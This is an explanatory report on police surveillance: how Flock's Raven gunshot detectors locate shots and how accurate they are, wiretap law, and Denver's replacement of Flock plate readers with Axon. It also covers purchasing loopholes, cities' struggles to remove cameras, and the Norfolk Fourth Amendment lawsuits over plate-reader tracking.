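Flock launched Raven, an audio sensor, in 2021. Like the plate readers, it can stand on one of Flock's poles and run on a solar panel. It records sound in five-second clips, and software checks each clip for gunfire. If the software detects a shot, the system estimates where it came from and alerts the police. An alert can also send out one of Flock's drones.

The software must first distinguish gunshots from other street sounds. *Short-Term Entropy of Signal Energy Used for Effective Detecting of Weak Gunshots* (Sigmund, 2024) describes one method, though Flock may not use it. The program cuts the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, divides each piece into ten slices, and calculates the share *e* of the piece's energy in each slice. It then computes the entropy, H = −Σ *e* ln *e*, which measures how evenly the energy is spread across the slices. A steady hum spreads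 its energy evenly, so its entropy is close to ln 10, or about 2.3. A muzzle blast typically lasts only 3 to 5 milliseconds, so most of its energy falls in two or three slices and the entropy is lower. The program counts anything below 1.2 as a shot. It correctly rejected six gunshot sound effects made for entertainment, which tend to last longer than real shots.

A slammed car door is also loud and short, so many systems add a second step. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a cheap prototype built to catch poachers. A simple filter runs all the time, and when loudness jumps suddenly, it passes a one-second clip to a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, which sorts the clip into "gunshot" or "other". The network learned from about 600 clips of gunshots and 4,400 of other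 sounds. Most of the gunshots came from AR-15 rifles, so a city where people mainly fire handguns would need different recordings.

The system then locates the source using the differences between the times the sound reaches each sensor, so it does not need the time of the shot itself. Sound travels at about 343 meters a second in air at 20 °C. If a bang reaches one sensor half a second before another, its source is about 172 meters nearer to the first.

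One difference is not enough to locate a shot, because many points are 172 meters nearer to one sensor than to another. Together they form a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the shot came from the point where the two cross. Suppose sensor B is 525 meters east of sensor A, and sensor C is 560 meters north of A. A bang reaches C 0.41 seconds after it reaches A, and B 0.51 seconds after it reaches A. The source is therefore about 140 meters nearer to A than to C, and 175 meters nearer to A than to B. The only point that fits both differences is 150 meters east and 200 meters north of A, which puts it 250 meters from A, 390 from C and 425 from B.

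Armies located artillery by sound in the First World War. In 1992 John Lahr, a government seismologist in Menlo Park, California, tried the techniques he used for earthquakes on the gunfire near his home. With five microphones, he could locate a shot to within a few tens of meters.

The calculation depends on knowing where the sensors are. If B in the example stood 30 meters farther east than the software's map showed, the software would place the shot about 19 meters from its true position, which on many streets is as far as the house next door. Flock can avoid this error by recording each Raven's actual location, and it probably does. But moving 30 sensors also changes which blocks are close enough to three sensors for a good estimate.

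Timing matters as much as position. A clock that is a tenth of a second off changes the calculated distance by 34 meters. An echo off a building takes a longer path than the direct sound, so if a sensor picks up only the echo, the gun will seem farther away than it is. Temperature also has an effect, since sound travels about 6 percent faster at 35°C than at freezing. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the air temperature. Their average error was under 6.5 meters over 25,000 square meters (about six acres) and under 15 meters over an area twice as large. However, they used a loudspeaker instead of a gun, and a city police department has to cover square miles of houses and traffic.

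### How often the alerts are right

Flock has claimed that Raven detects gunshots with 90 percent accuracy. Sigmund distinguishes two possible meanings of that figure. Precision is the share of alerts triggered by actual gunshots, and it falls when something else, such as a firework, sets off an alert (a false positive). Recall is the share of gunshots that produced an alert, and it falls when the system misses a shot (a false negative).

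San Jose, California, reported that in February 2023 it confirmed gunfire in 50 percent of Raven alerts and found that 34 percent were false alarms. Flock recalibrated the sensors, and by July the city confirmed gunfire in 81 percent of alerts and found that 7 percent were false alarms. Some later accounts mislabel the false alarms as "false negatives", which are missed shots and produce no alert.

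The remaining alerts, 16 percent before the recalibration and 12 percent after it, fall into neither group, presumably because police found no proof either way. Raven's precision in July was therefore between 81 and 93 percent. Flock's 90 percent figure, if it refers to alerts, holds for San Jose only if at least three quarters of the undecided alerts were real gunshots.

The large improvement spared officers many trips to fireworks and backfiring cars, but it doesn't show that Raven became better at detecting gunshots. The easiest way to cut false alarms is to raise the software's threshold for sending an alert, which usually makes it miss more real shots too. To measure what share of real shots Raven detects, a city needs a separate record of gunfire, such as police test shots or shell casings found where no alert came in. The San Jose figures are also more than three years old, and Flock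 may have changed the software since.

A gunshot detector can do well in a test and still produce mostly false alerts on a street, for the same reason that an accurate plate reader can. The prototype that Wang and colleagues built scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That means it would get about 85 percent right if there were equal numbers of shots and other sounds and the errors were split evenly between them. Suppose a neighborhood has 100 gunshots in a month and 1,000 other bangs that resemble them. A detector with that accuracy would catch 85 of the shots and flag 150 of the other bangs, so only 36 percent of its alerts would be right. The share would be much lower around the Fourth of July because of fireworks.

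ShotSpotter, Raven's older and better-known rival, has the same gap between its test results and its performance in cities. According to *Deep Spectrogram Learning for Gunshot Classification* (2025), independent studies have found it up to 97 percent accurate in controlled conditions, but its performance in real cities varies. Some evaluations found that it sped up police responses, improved evidence collection, and helped with shootings that nobody reported to 911. Other analyses found no statistically significant drop in violent crime or gun homicides. A system can still help a city reach wounded people sooner, even if it doesn't reduce the number of shootings.

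Courts have examined ShotSpotter's accuracy more closely than most city councils have. *When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025) describes a murder case in Springfield, Massachusetts, in which the automatic report placed five shots about 200 to 300 yards from the body. An employee of ShotSpotter's parent company later adjusted the data by hand and moved the shots to the exact address where police had found the body. The employee admitted to undocumented discussions with police before choosing that location, and the company refused to disclose how the adjustment worked. The company also advertised that the system would capture 85 percent of "all detectable events" within a set radius, but its expert conceded in court that this was a policy statement, not a guarantee.

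The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2025 because the other evidence was overwhelming. In 2021, a California appeals court reversed a conviction because the trial had included no expert testimony on matters such as ShotSpotter's margin of error. In that case, a ShotSpotter recording was the strongest evidence that the defendant's gun was semi-automatic. The two rulings are consistent, since an estimate from microphones can support other evidence but is weak as the only proof.

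### The plan to detect "human distress"

In October 2025 Flock announced that its Ravens would begin to detect "human distress". Its advertisements showed police receiving an alert when a sensor picked up screaming. The feature could alert police when a person under attack can't reach a phone and neighbors don't call. The EFF objected that microphones sold to detect gunshots would now listen for human voices.

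The objection describes the technology accurately. The recordings that Sigmund used for testing include human screams among the sounds that a gunshot detector should ignore. Flock planned to detect screams, so its software would have had to analyze voices closely enough to tell fear from excitement. Children at playgrounds and people watching football games also scream, and a system that cannot reliably tell gunshots from fireworks would probably have sent police to many of them.

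In July 2026, after a public backlash, Flock said in a blog post that it would no longer introduce the feature. This was a real concession, but it limited only what the software would detect and removed no microphones. Flock had announced the feature for its existing product, so adding it presumably required only an update. Since Flock's police contracts already cover other sounds, such as breaking glass, a council that wants a device to detect only gunshots should put that limit in its contract.

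### What the sensors record, and the law on recording speech

Gunshot detection software has to process sound before it can recognize a shot in it. Police who use these detectors have said that recording begins only after a shot, but this can be true only of the audio a system keeps. Raven handles audio in five-second clips. A muzzle blast takes up about a thousandth of a clip, and the rest contains any other sound within range, which could include about a dozen words spoken at a normal pace.

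Audio sensors have picked up people's voices before. Privacy SOS's *Shot-spotter is listening to more than just gun violence* describes a Massachusetts case in which police used ShotSpotter to listen to someone shouting on a public street. Massachusetts law forbids secretly recording a conversation without court approval, and Privacy SOS argued that the police broke the law if they had no warrant.

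The Code of Virginia's *Chapter 6. Interception of Wire, Electronic or Oral Communications* makes it a felony to intentionally intercept an oral communication with a device. It is looser in that it lets a person record a conversation if one participant has agreed beforehand. That exception does not help the operator of a microphone on a pole, because none of the people talking nearby has agreed to be recorded.

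Whether a Raven breaks the law depends mostly on two definitions. The law protects speech only if the speaker expects nobody to intercept it and the circumstances justify that expectation. Someone yelling across a street can hardly claim this, but two people talking quietly in their own yard have a much better claim. A Roanoke resident who did not know about a nearby sensor would have had no reason to lower their voice.

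The second definition says that to "intercept" a communication is to acquire its contents, including its "substance, purport or meaning". A gunshot has no such contents, and a wordless scream arguably has none either, though a cry of "help" does. Flock could argue that software which scans a clip for a bang and then discards it never acquires anyone's words. But the Code of Virginia has a separate term, "monitor", for actually hearing or seeing an intercepted communication, which suggests that an interception can take place before anyone listens. The requirement of intent also protects Flock and the police, since they install a gunshot detector to catch gunshots, and any speech it picks up is accidental. It would protect them less if they set the same microphone to respond to voices.

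A court order would not solve the problem for a city, because in Virginia only the attorney general or the chief deputy can apply for one and the state police carry out the interception. The interception must also be likely to produce evidence of a listed felony, such as murder or kidnapping. If police recorded a private conversation unlawfully, prosecutors could not use its contents or any evidence derived from them in a Virginia court.

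Engineers can avoid much of this by keeping the audio inside the sensor. In the anti-poaching prototype, each unit classifies the clip and transmits only the timing data needed to locate the shot, so no audio leaves it by radio. A police department that bought such a system couldn't replay a clip before sending officers, so it would lose one way of catching false alarms.

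## Denver: ending a contract and choosing another supplier

In 2024 Denver put up 111 Flock cameras at 70 intersections for an eight-month pilot program. Mayor Mike Johnston's office then proposed a two-year extension for $666,000. After residents objected, the office dropped its support and asked the city council to vote the proposal down. The council rejected it 12–0 on May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025). The police kept using the cameras for almost 11 more months.

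They could do so because contracts need the council's approval only if they are worth more than $500,000. Over the summer the mayor's office signed a shorter deal for $498,500, according to Marques's *Mass Opposition to Flock Surveillance Grows in Denver* (2025). The rejected extension would have cost $3,000 per camera per year. At that rate the summer deal, which ran out in October, should have cost well under $200,000, so the $498,500 probably includes what Denver had already paid for the pilot.

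Objections grew in the meantime. Denverite reported in *Denver council delays vote on Axon license-plate surveillance amid public debate* (2026) that for months city officials had not known agencies around the country could search Denver's scans. Records released in Illinois showed that federal ATF agents had used the Loveland, Colorado, police department's access for an immigration investigation, and Denver then stopped sharing its data with Loveland. The mayor's office said it knew of no case of ICE using scans from Denver's cameras.

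On October 22, Johnston extended the contract for five months at no cost, so the council again had no vote. Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers* quotes council member Flor Alvidrez as "tired of seeing major public safety decisions made behind council's back". The announcement came hours before a town hall against the cameras. Reporters estimated the crowd at between just over 250 people and close to 700, with the higher figure from Colorado Politics' *Anger grows as Denver mayor extends Flock camera contract* (2025).

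The free extension had stricter terms. Flock agreed to pay $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with the federal government. The city also blocked every outside agency from the data until that agency promised in writing not to pass it to federal authorities. Before that, more than 80 agencies and four FBI agents in Colorado had access, according to Denver7's *Denver bans sharing of license plate reader data with the feds*. Sarah Parady, Flock's most persistent critic on the city council, replied that Denver could have stayed out of the sharing networks all along.

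Nine of the 13 council members asked the city auditor, Tim O'Brien, not to sign the extension, CBS News reported. He refused to sign it in February 2026, citing "a risk of liability for the city". He said that 80 percent of those with access to the data worked outside Denver's Department of Public Safety, according to CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*. The mayor's office answered that the contract had taken effect when Johnston signed it and that O'Brien had no lawful reason to withhold his signature, and the cameras stayed on despite his refusal.

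By then the city was already looking for another supplier and had invited bids on February 13, according to the ACLU of Colorado (2026). On February 24 Johnston announced that Denver would leave Flock for Axon. Two months earlier the council had approved a five-year, $27 million contract with Axon to supply the police with 2,563 body cameras and 2,175 Tasers, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

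### The vote on Axon

Denver's new contract provides 50 cameras for a year for $150,000, again $3,000 per camera. That is far below the approval limit, but Johnston still asked the council for a vote, having told it in October that he would bring it a long-term agreement. Only Denver police and the fire department's arson investigators may search the scans, and they must enter a case number and a reason, according to Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026). Scans are deleted after 21 days unless police need them in an active investigation. The city owns the data, and Axon may not sell it, use it to train AI models or apply facial recognition.

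The council received the contract on March 13, five days before a committee voted on it. The city's surveillance task force, which the mayor's office had promised after the May 2025 vote, received it the day after the committee vote. In a letter urging the council to vote no, task force members and more than 30 community groups complained that the city was again buying the technology before writing any rules for it. They quoted Axon's ethics board, which had said in 2019 that police should not acquire plate readers without an open, democratic process. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned in 2022. Denverite attributes the resignations to Axon's plan for a Taser-armed drone. The letter instead emphasizes the board's warnings about real-time surveillance, which are relevant to Denver because Axon's plate readers there can stream live video.

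More than 40 people signed up to speak against the contract at the March 23 hearing, over three times as many as signed up in favor. Some supporters said the stronger data protections had persuaded them. Maria Alicia, a local business owner, argued that serious crimes would be "harder to solve" without the cameras. The mayor's policy director, Tim Hoffman, credited Flock's cameras with helping police make 528 arrests and recover 446 stolen vehicles since the summer of 2024, according to Denver7's *Denver City Council narrowly approves Axon contract to replace Flock cameras*.

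On March 31, the day the Flock contract ended, the council approved the Axon contract 7 to 6. Kevin Flynn, who voted for it, said the contract had "stronger safeguards and recourse" than an ordinance would. The city can cancel the contract at any time, which supports his view, but the contract runs for only a year and binds only Axon, while an ordinance would also cover the next supplier. Parady objected that the contract left the police and the mayor to decide whether to add cameras, as they had with Flock. Hoffman promised no expansion during the year. Shontel Lewis, who also voted no, pointed to Axon's ties to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (The Denver Gazette, 2026).

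Johnston said the new terms ensured that "no federal agency or federal agent can access this data—now or ever", but the contract makes exceptions for subpoenas, warrants and court orders, according to Denverite. Axon has pledged to fight subpoenas in court, but it could lose.

### Buying cameras without a vote

Police elsewhere have also acquired cameras before elected officials debated them. According to the EFF (2025), this happens through free trials, prices below an approval limit, cooperative purchasing, and consent agendas, which are lists of supposedly routine items that a council passes in a single vote. A free trial needs no purchase approval, and by the time the first bill arrives, the police already rely on the cameras. Refusing to pay then means taking a tool away from them, which is politically harder than declining to buy it.

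A spending limit is a poor way to decide which camera purchases need review. At $3,000 a year each, eight cameras fit under a $25,000 limit, yet they can record most of the cars that enter a small town. In August 2026, Larsen Jay, a commissioner in Knox County, Tennessee, found purchases of $24,990 among the sheriff's payments to Flock, just under the county's $25,000 review limit, along with pairs of $12,500 purchases. Jay said a price at the limit "minus ten bucks" was a red flag, according to WIVK's *Knox Commissioners Question Flock Camera Purchases Made Below Review Threshold* (2026). A representative of the sheriff's office conceded the point "as far as appearances".

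The payments totaled $274,720, nearly 11 times the limit, according to farragutpress' *ALPR cameras being taken down after unanimous vote* (2026). Nobody has shown that the sheriff's staff split them on purpose, and Jay said intent did not matter. The commission looked into the program because the sheriff's office proposed using state grant money to add 270 cameras to the roughly 140 already operating.

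In cooperative purchasing, one organization takes bids and negotiates a contract, and other governments buy on its terms without taking their own bids. This saves a small police department a lot of work, but the town may never compare suppliers or argue over what happens to its data. Buyers can still negotiate changes to the terms. The Des Moines City Council used a contract from Sourcewell, a purchasing cooperative, to buy five years of Motorola's plate reader software for $157,200, and the city was negotiating its own changes to that contract.

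Some cities bundle plate readers into much larger purchases. In August 2026, Hayward, California, listed a five-year Axon package of up to $2,945,000 as one agenda item (City of Hayward, 2026). The package included 64 replacement plate readers, drones and software for a police information center. A council member who wanted the drones but not the plate readers would have had to get the item split or vote against both. In Glenwood Springs, Colorado, the council authorized a ten-year Axon contract without competing bids. A local attorney asked the council to reconsider in *Objection to Resolution 2026-10 and the Sole-Source Contract with Axon Enterprise, Inc* (2026).

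### Getting out of a contract

The simplest way to end a contract is to let it expire, as Denver did, provided that the city gives notice before an automatic renewal. Whether a city can leave early depends on its contract. In March 2026 Berkeley, California, was considering an agreement that it could end early only if Flock committed a "material breach", which the agreement did not define, and failed to fix it within 30 days. Flock would be able to end the agreement if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation, but Berkeley would have no matching right. The city's civilian oversight body, the Police Accountability Board, described these terms in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026).

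The same agreement capped Flock's liability at the previous 12 months' fees, or roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each program. A single fine under Denver's free extension would have exceeded that cap. The board recommended financial penalties that are not subject to the cap and a right to end the contract on reasonable notice. It also told the council that the city has the most leverage before it signs.

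Knox County's commissioners could not confirm whether the sheriff's office still had an active agreement with Flock, WPLN reported. On August 31 they voted 11 to 0 to remove the fixed cameras within 30 days and to prohibit new agreements. Several warned that a law interfering with an existing contract might be unconstitutional, so the ordinance did not cancel any contract. The county may still owe Flock money. "I don't mind cutting checks back," Jay said. The draft published by Knox County (2026) bans fixed plate readers from every supplier and defines readers in patrol cars separately.

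In Dane County, Wisconsin, the county board voted 32 to 1 in April to stop funding the sheriff's agreement with Flock, according to Bolts, a magazine that covers local government.

Clifford Barnes, who heads the Denver police cyber bureau, told the council that the city's data would be purged as soon as the contract ended. Knox County ordered its data destroyed except for scans that matter to an investigation. Neither step deletes copies that outside agencies saved while they had access. Flock would also have kept its usual right to data stripped of identifying details after Berkeley's contract ended, and the city's oversight board argued that such data are easy to link back to people. Even without a plate number, a neighbor may recognize the driver from a record of a gray car with a roof rack that passes the same corner every morning.

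### Cameras that stayed up

Because Flock owns the cameras, cities usually wait for the company to collect them, and some have waited much longer than Denver did. According to The Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor's office requests delay on Axon ALPR contract vote*, the city planned to put its cameras into a "decommission mode" in the meantime. Council member Paul Kashmann was uncomfortable with this because residents could not see the change, and he asked for hoods over the cameras until they were removed. City officials later said the cameras had come down on March 31.

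Verona, Wisconsin, a suburb of Madison, had only three Flock cameras. The city council voted in the fall of 2025 not to renew the contract, which lapsed in December, but the cameras were still up in February. Mayor Luke Diaz told the Wisconsin Examiner that police had asked Flock several times to remove them. Meanwhile, Flock's sales staff were calling the city about a new contract, according to Bolts. 404 Media's *Flock Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment* describes city emails that include a Flock work order to maintain the cameras instead of removing them. The order may have been a clerical mistake, but it did not reassure the city.

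Verona covered the cameras with black plastic bags. Flock insisted that they had not been operating since the contract ended, while Diaz was "100% certain" that they had. A former customer would struggle to settle this dispute because Flock controls the servers that hold the records of what the cameras sent.

Evanston, Illinois, told Flock in August 2025 to shut down its 19 cameras and gave 30 days' notice to end the contract. Flock took down 15, then put cameras back up, and the city covered them. The company replied in a statement that "the cameras are not active and will be uninstalled" and that it hoped to "resume our successful partnership". It did not say when it would remove the cameras or why it had reinstalled them, according to Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*.

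Eugene, Oregon, asked Flock to turn off the city's cameras in October 2025, but Flock reactivated one, and the police learned of this from a resident, according to the Berkeley board. Eugene ended its contract that December. Neighboring Springfield left Flock at the same time, before turning its cameras on, OPB reported in *Eugene and Springfield both announce end of Flock camera usage* (2025).

Officials in Dayton, Ohio, covered their cameras with bags partly because the police were not sure whether the cameras were still active. The city also did not seem to know whether it was allowed to take them down, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*. Dayton had already spent $30,000 auditing how police used them. A removal deadline in the original contract, with a penalty for missing it, would have spared these cities most of the trouble.

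### Whether another supplier solves the problem

Many officials who drop Flock still want plate readers. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, declined to renew its Flock contract and gave its police 120 days to find a supplier that offers more control over data. Its mayor, Julia Arata-Fratta, said the city was "not against the technology", according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*. Fresno's council approved a switch to Axon over residents' objections, according to Morano's *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (2026). Lewis's *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails* (2026) reports that Cleveland's council plans to vote on an Axon contract on December 7.

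Denver's switch made the clearest difference to data sharing. Axon has no database that police across the country can search, so nobody can expose Denver's scans by leaving a national setting on, as happened in Mountain View. But Axon told Denver7 that "sharing, if any, is directly initiated by the customer", so a police department can still choose to share. Denver's police chief, Ron Thomas, says his department won't. The city had already closed off much of this access in October, while it was still with Flock, so part of the improvement came from the terms it demanded rather than the change of company.

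The retention period fell from 30 days to 21, which is still three times Flock's current default of seven. Data ownership hardly changed, since Denver also owned its data under the Flock contract. Los Angeles and Flock could not agree on control over data. Denver's ban on using the data to train AI improved on Flock's standard terms, but Dunwoody got the same ban from Flock by insisting on it.

Denver residents probably gained most from the number of cameras falling by more than half. But homeowner associations and businesses in the city still have Flock cameras, and Barnes said police could use them if the owners agreed.

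Switching to Axon also gives one company more of Denver's police data. The Berkeley board warned that a city loses bargaining power when it buys its plate readers, video and drones from one supplier, because leaving means new hardware, retraining and moving years of data. The board was writing about Flock, but its argument applies just as well to Axon, which now supplies Denver's police with plate readers, body cameras and Tasers.

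Contract length matters for the same reason. Reno, Nevada, replaced its Flock cameras in October 2026 under an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon, which the council approved 5 to 2, according to Heath's *Flock is out in Reno* (2026). The agreement covers more than plate readers, so its price is not comparable with Denver's. Denver can reconsider every year, while Reno is committed to Axon until about 2034, and Axon's products will change a great deal by then. Reno's ability to leave early would depend on its termination clause.

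In Albany, California, a small city next to Berkeley, the council rejected a new supplier despite a better contract. It had asked for suppliers with a record of transparency and received six proposals. The police recommended Motorola, with 24 cameras in place of Flock's 34. Chief Greg Galliano said the department had built its "own high standards and values" into the contract. On September 8, 2026, three days before the Flock contract expired, four council members voted to reject the Motorola deal and the fifth abstained, according to Aleksey's *Flock is out* (2026).

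One of the four, Robin López, said another agency using Flock had wrongly run his plate as stolen. John Miki wanted the police to have good tools but voted no because residents did not trust the companies that hold the data and worried that others could get at it "with ill intent". Changing suppliers does little to address that objection, since Motorola's cameras would also have recorded every passing car.

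Debate in Denver has shifted from the choice of supplier to how police use the data. On December 1, The Denver Focal reported in *Denver Councilmembers Push Warrant Requirement for License Plate Surveillance Searches* (2026) that several council members had proposed requiring officers to get a warrant before searching plate reader data. The Axon contract expires on March 31, 2027.

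## Norfolk, Virginia: whether the cameras need a warrant

Two drivers in the Norfolk, Virginia, area argue that the US Constitution already requires a warrant, which the Denver council members want to require by city law. Norfolk put up its Flock cameras in 2023. The police chief said drivers would find it "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance without running into a camera", according to the Institute for Justice's *Norfolk Virginia Camera Surveillance*. A state judge ruled against the cameras in 2024, and a federal judge ruled for them in January 2026. The federal case is now on appeal.

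### From one glimpse to a record of movements

The Fourth Amendment protects people and their homes, papers and belongings against "unreasonable searches". Police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search under the amendment, and a judge grants one only if the evidence gives probable cause to suspect a crime. The amendment sets no limit on what doesn't count as a search. Judges can exclude evidence that police gathered without a warrant they needed, so defendants have a strong reason to argue that police needed one.

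Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), judges have asked whether a person expected privacy and whether society would consider that expectation reasonable. Drivers have a weak claim under this test. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court said that people on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements, because anyone can watch them. A single scan captures only what a passerby could see, and the law requires drivers to display the plate. Even the Norfolk plaintiffs accept that one photograph does not violate anyone's rights.

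In *Opinion and Order* (2026), the main ruling in the Norfolk lawsuit, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia traced how the Supreme Court then qualified this rule. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and recorded its location to within 50 to 100 feet for four weeks. The Court held that this was a Fourth Amendment search because the police had physically trespassed on the car. Five of the nine justices, in two separate opinions, also said that tracking someone for that long could invade privacy even without a trespass. Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed trips that such tracking would reveal, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a defense lawyer and a mosque.

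Under what lawyers call the mosaic argument, a person's trips together show how he lives, even though each is visible to passersby, because no passerby sees them all. A federal appeals court wrote in 2010 that someone who knows all of another person's travels can tell whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily or cheats on his wife, and can learn "not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts". The argument's weakness is that it has no threshold for how many observations make a mosaic.

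*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied similar reasoning to phones. Police investigating robberies had obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone from his carriers without a warrant, an average of 101 a day. Most covered a 127-day period. The Supreme Court held that this was a Fourth Amendment search, because people reasonably expect police not to record "the whole of their physical movements". It was also troubled that carriers store everyone's locations, which lets police look up where people were before they became suspects. Flock's database allows this too. But the Court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras, so both sides in Norfolk can cite *Carpenter*.

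In 2021, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, extended *Carpenter* to surveillance of a whole city. Baltimore's police had hired planes to photograph about 90 percent of the city for around 12 hours a day, and the police kept the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but police could follow a dot and work out who it was. A closely divided court ruled that looking at this data was a Fourth Amendment search, and Davis had to follow that decision.

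### The state courts

In June 2024 a judge of the Norfolk Circuit Court, a state trial court, ruled in a criminal case that collecting location data with the city's 172 Flock cameras was a Fourth Amendment search. The judge compared the database to the GPS tracker in *United States v. Jones* and excluded the evidence because police had no warrant. The ruling did not bind other judges, but it encouraged opponents of the cameras elsewhere.

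On October 14, 2025, Virginia's Court of Appeals disagreed with the 2024 ruling about the same 172 cameras in *Commonwealth v. Church*. It found them less intrusive than the phone records in *Carpenter* or the planes over Baltimore, even when Norfolk kept scans for 30 days. *Church* has a 2025 docket number, so it was probably a separate prosecution and not an appeal of the 2024 ruling, but it still leaves that ruling with little weight in Virginia.

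### Two drivers sue the city

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued Norfolk in federal court on October 21, 2024, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Lawsuit Challenges Virginia City's Use of Over 170 Cameras* (2024). Schmidt lives in the city and retired from the Navy after 22 years. Arrington lives in nearby Portsmouth and drives into Norfolk every day to see clients of her home health care business. Neither is suspected of a crime. Judge Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia refused to dismiss the suit in February 2025. The court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that the cameras might be recording the whole of the plaintiffs' movements if their allegations were true.

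Experts for both sides then analyzed four and a half months of the plaintiffs' scans, so the court record shows how much the city's cameras collect on ordinary drivers. Most rulings on plate readers come from criminal cases, in which the judge sees only what police found on one suspect.

By then the city had 176 cameras in only 75 clusters, with as many as four at a single intersection. Norfolk covers 66 square miles and has about 1,700 miles of road. The cameras had photographed the plaintiffs' cars about 475 and 325 times. On average they captured each full plate two or three times a day. When they captured a car more than once in a day, the scans were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Both cars were among the 5 percent with the most matches, so the city has much less data on most drivers. Norfolk keeps scans for 21 days, down from 30 before a state law took effect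 in July 2025, although officers can download them and keep them longer.

On January 27, 2026, Davis ruled for the city without a trial. He found that Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the recording of their cars, which happens whenever they pass a camera. They could not challenge police searches of the database, because nobody had searched for their plates outside the lawsuit. The city argued that the lack of searches was enough to defeat their case, since the photographs don't reveal anyone's movements unless someone looks them up. Davis did not decide that point and instead considered what police could learn if they did search.

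Davis concluded that the cameras did not reveal enough about drivers' movements to require a warrant. Carpenter's phone had produced 30 to 50 times as many location points a day, and the Baltimore planes had tracked everyone outdoors in daylight. Davis compared Norfolk's system to covering those aerial images with black paper that had 75 holes in it. The system does not consistently show where a trip began or ended, or where the driver stopped. He wrote that cameras might become too intrusive at some point, but "not today" in Norfolk.

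The plaintiffs also argued that police can fill the gaps with other information, such as doorbell video or a stakeout. Davis replied that the more of this work police have to do, the less the cameras themselves are tracking anyone. In Baltimore the images already showed the whole route, and police needed other information mainly to identify the person who took it.

Some of the facts Davis relied on are weaker than they look. The cameras cover a tiny share of Norfolk's roads, but they record a much larger share of its traffic because they stand at busy intersections, near freeway ramps and on the main routes into and out of the city. The comparison with Carpenter's phone also exaggerates the difference, since a phone keeps reporting its location while its owner sleeps, but a parked car has no new location to record. The counts also cover only the city's own cameras, leaving out the 43 private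 Flock cameras in Norfolk that police can access and the data they can exchange with other Virginia agencies.

The best argument for requiring a warrant is that the system records everyone before police suspect anyone. Officers who wanted to know where Schmidt drove three weeks ago would once have had to follow him that day. Now they can retrieve roughly 40 to 60 dated locations for him, and even one might reveal a visit to a clinic. Davis answered that police may lawfully put a camera outside a church and identify everyone who attends, and that *Carpenter* was about all of a person's movements, not one visit. This is a fair reading of the cases, but it leaves drivers unprotected when a single sensitive trip takes them past a camera.

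The city's best argument is that each camera records only what any bystander could see, and that the cameras together miss most of a car's movements. Davis, quoting a case about Richmond's cameras, wrote that the cameras capture "images of locations, not individuals". He also thought legislatures should have room to set their own limits on new technology, as Virginia had done, but that courts must step in if those limits are too loose.

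### How many cameras would be too many

Davis wrote that no fixed number of location points is "too many". But he wrote that his reasoning might change if, for example, a city had cameras at one street corner after another, because the result might resemble the tracking that worried the five justices in *Jones*.

Norfolk is far from that. If its 75 clusters were spread evenly, each would be a little under a mile from the next. Placing one every quarter of a mile in each direction would take about 1,050 clusters, 14 times as many as the city has. Cameras would then record a car about 20 times on a five-mile drive across town, and police could often tell within a few blocks where it had stopped. Under Davis's reasoning, drivers would probably begin to win somewhere around that density, though he might draw the line elsewhere. A city would not need to reach the 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*,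 because the tracker in *Jones* followed only a car.

At Denver's price of $3,000 per camera, such a network would cost Norfolk more than $7 million a year, so the city is unlikely to build it soon. But police can close the gaps with moving cameras, such as the plate readers in about 1,500 Los Angeles patrol cars. Davis's ruling depends on Norfolk's cameras staying in one place.

The retention period also matters because doubling it doubles the number of scans police can find, even with no new cameras. But a short period may not remove the need for a warrant. The Institute for Justice points out that the Supreme Court in *Carpenter* required one for just seven days of phone records.

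Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio had faced the same problem in a 2025 robbery case. In his *Opinion and Order*, he called it a "close and difficult constitutional question". He allowed the evidence because the scans left long stretches of the defendant's driving unrecorded. But he warned that the technology had made "a qualitative leap forward" compared with most earlier cases, and that police who used it without a warrant were putting their evidence at risk.

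### The weight of the other rulings

Flock says that courts have overwhelmingly upheld the use of its cameras. On the day of Davis's decision, its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said that more than 30 state and federal courts had found that using fixed plate readers is not a Fourth Amendment search (Flock Safety, *Federal Court in Norfolk VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology*, 2026). Davis likewise wrote that courts had ruled this way "almost uniformly". In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed in a machine gun case. Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the use of a plate reader was not a Fourth Amendment search, so police had not needed a warrant.

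Flock is right about the count, but many of these cases involved very few scans. *N.D.Ohio*, a legal blog post, reproduces a list from Calabrese's opinion in which police had two images in one case, sightings at three locations in another, and about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks in a third. One of the larger records had 106 results from 33 locations over four and a half months. A judge can allow a search that returns two images without deciding whether police may retrieve a month of someone's driving.

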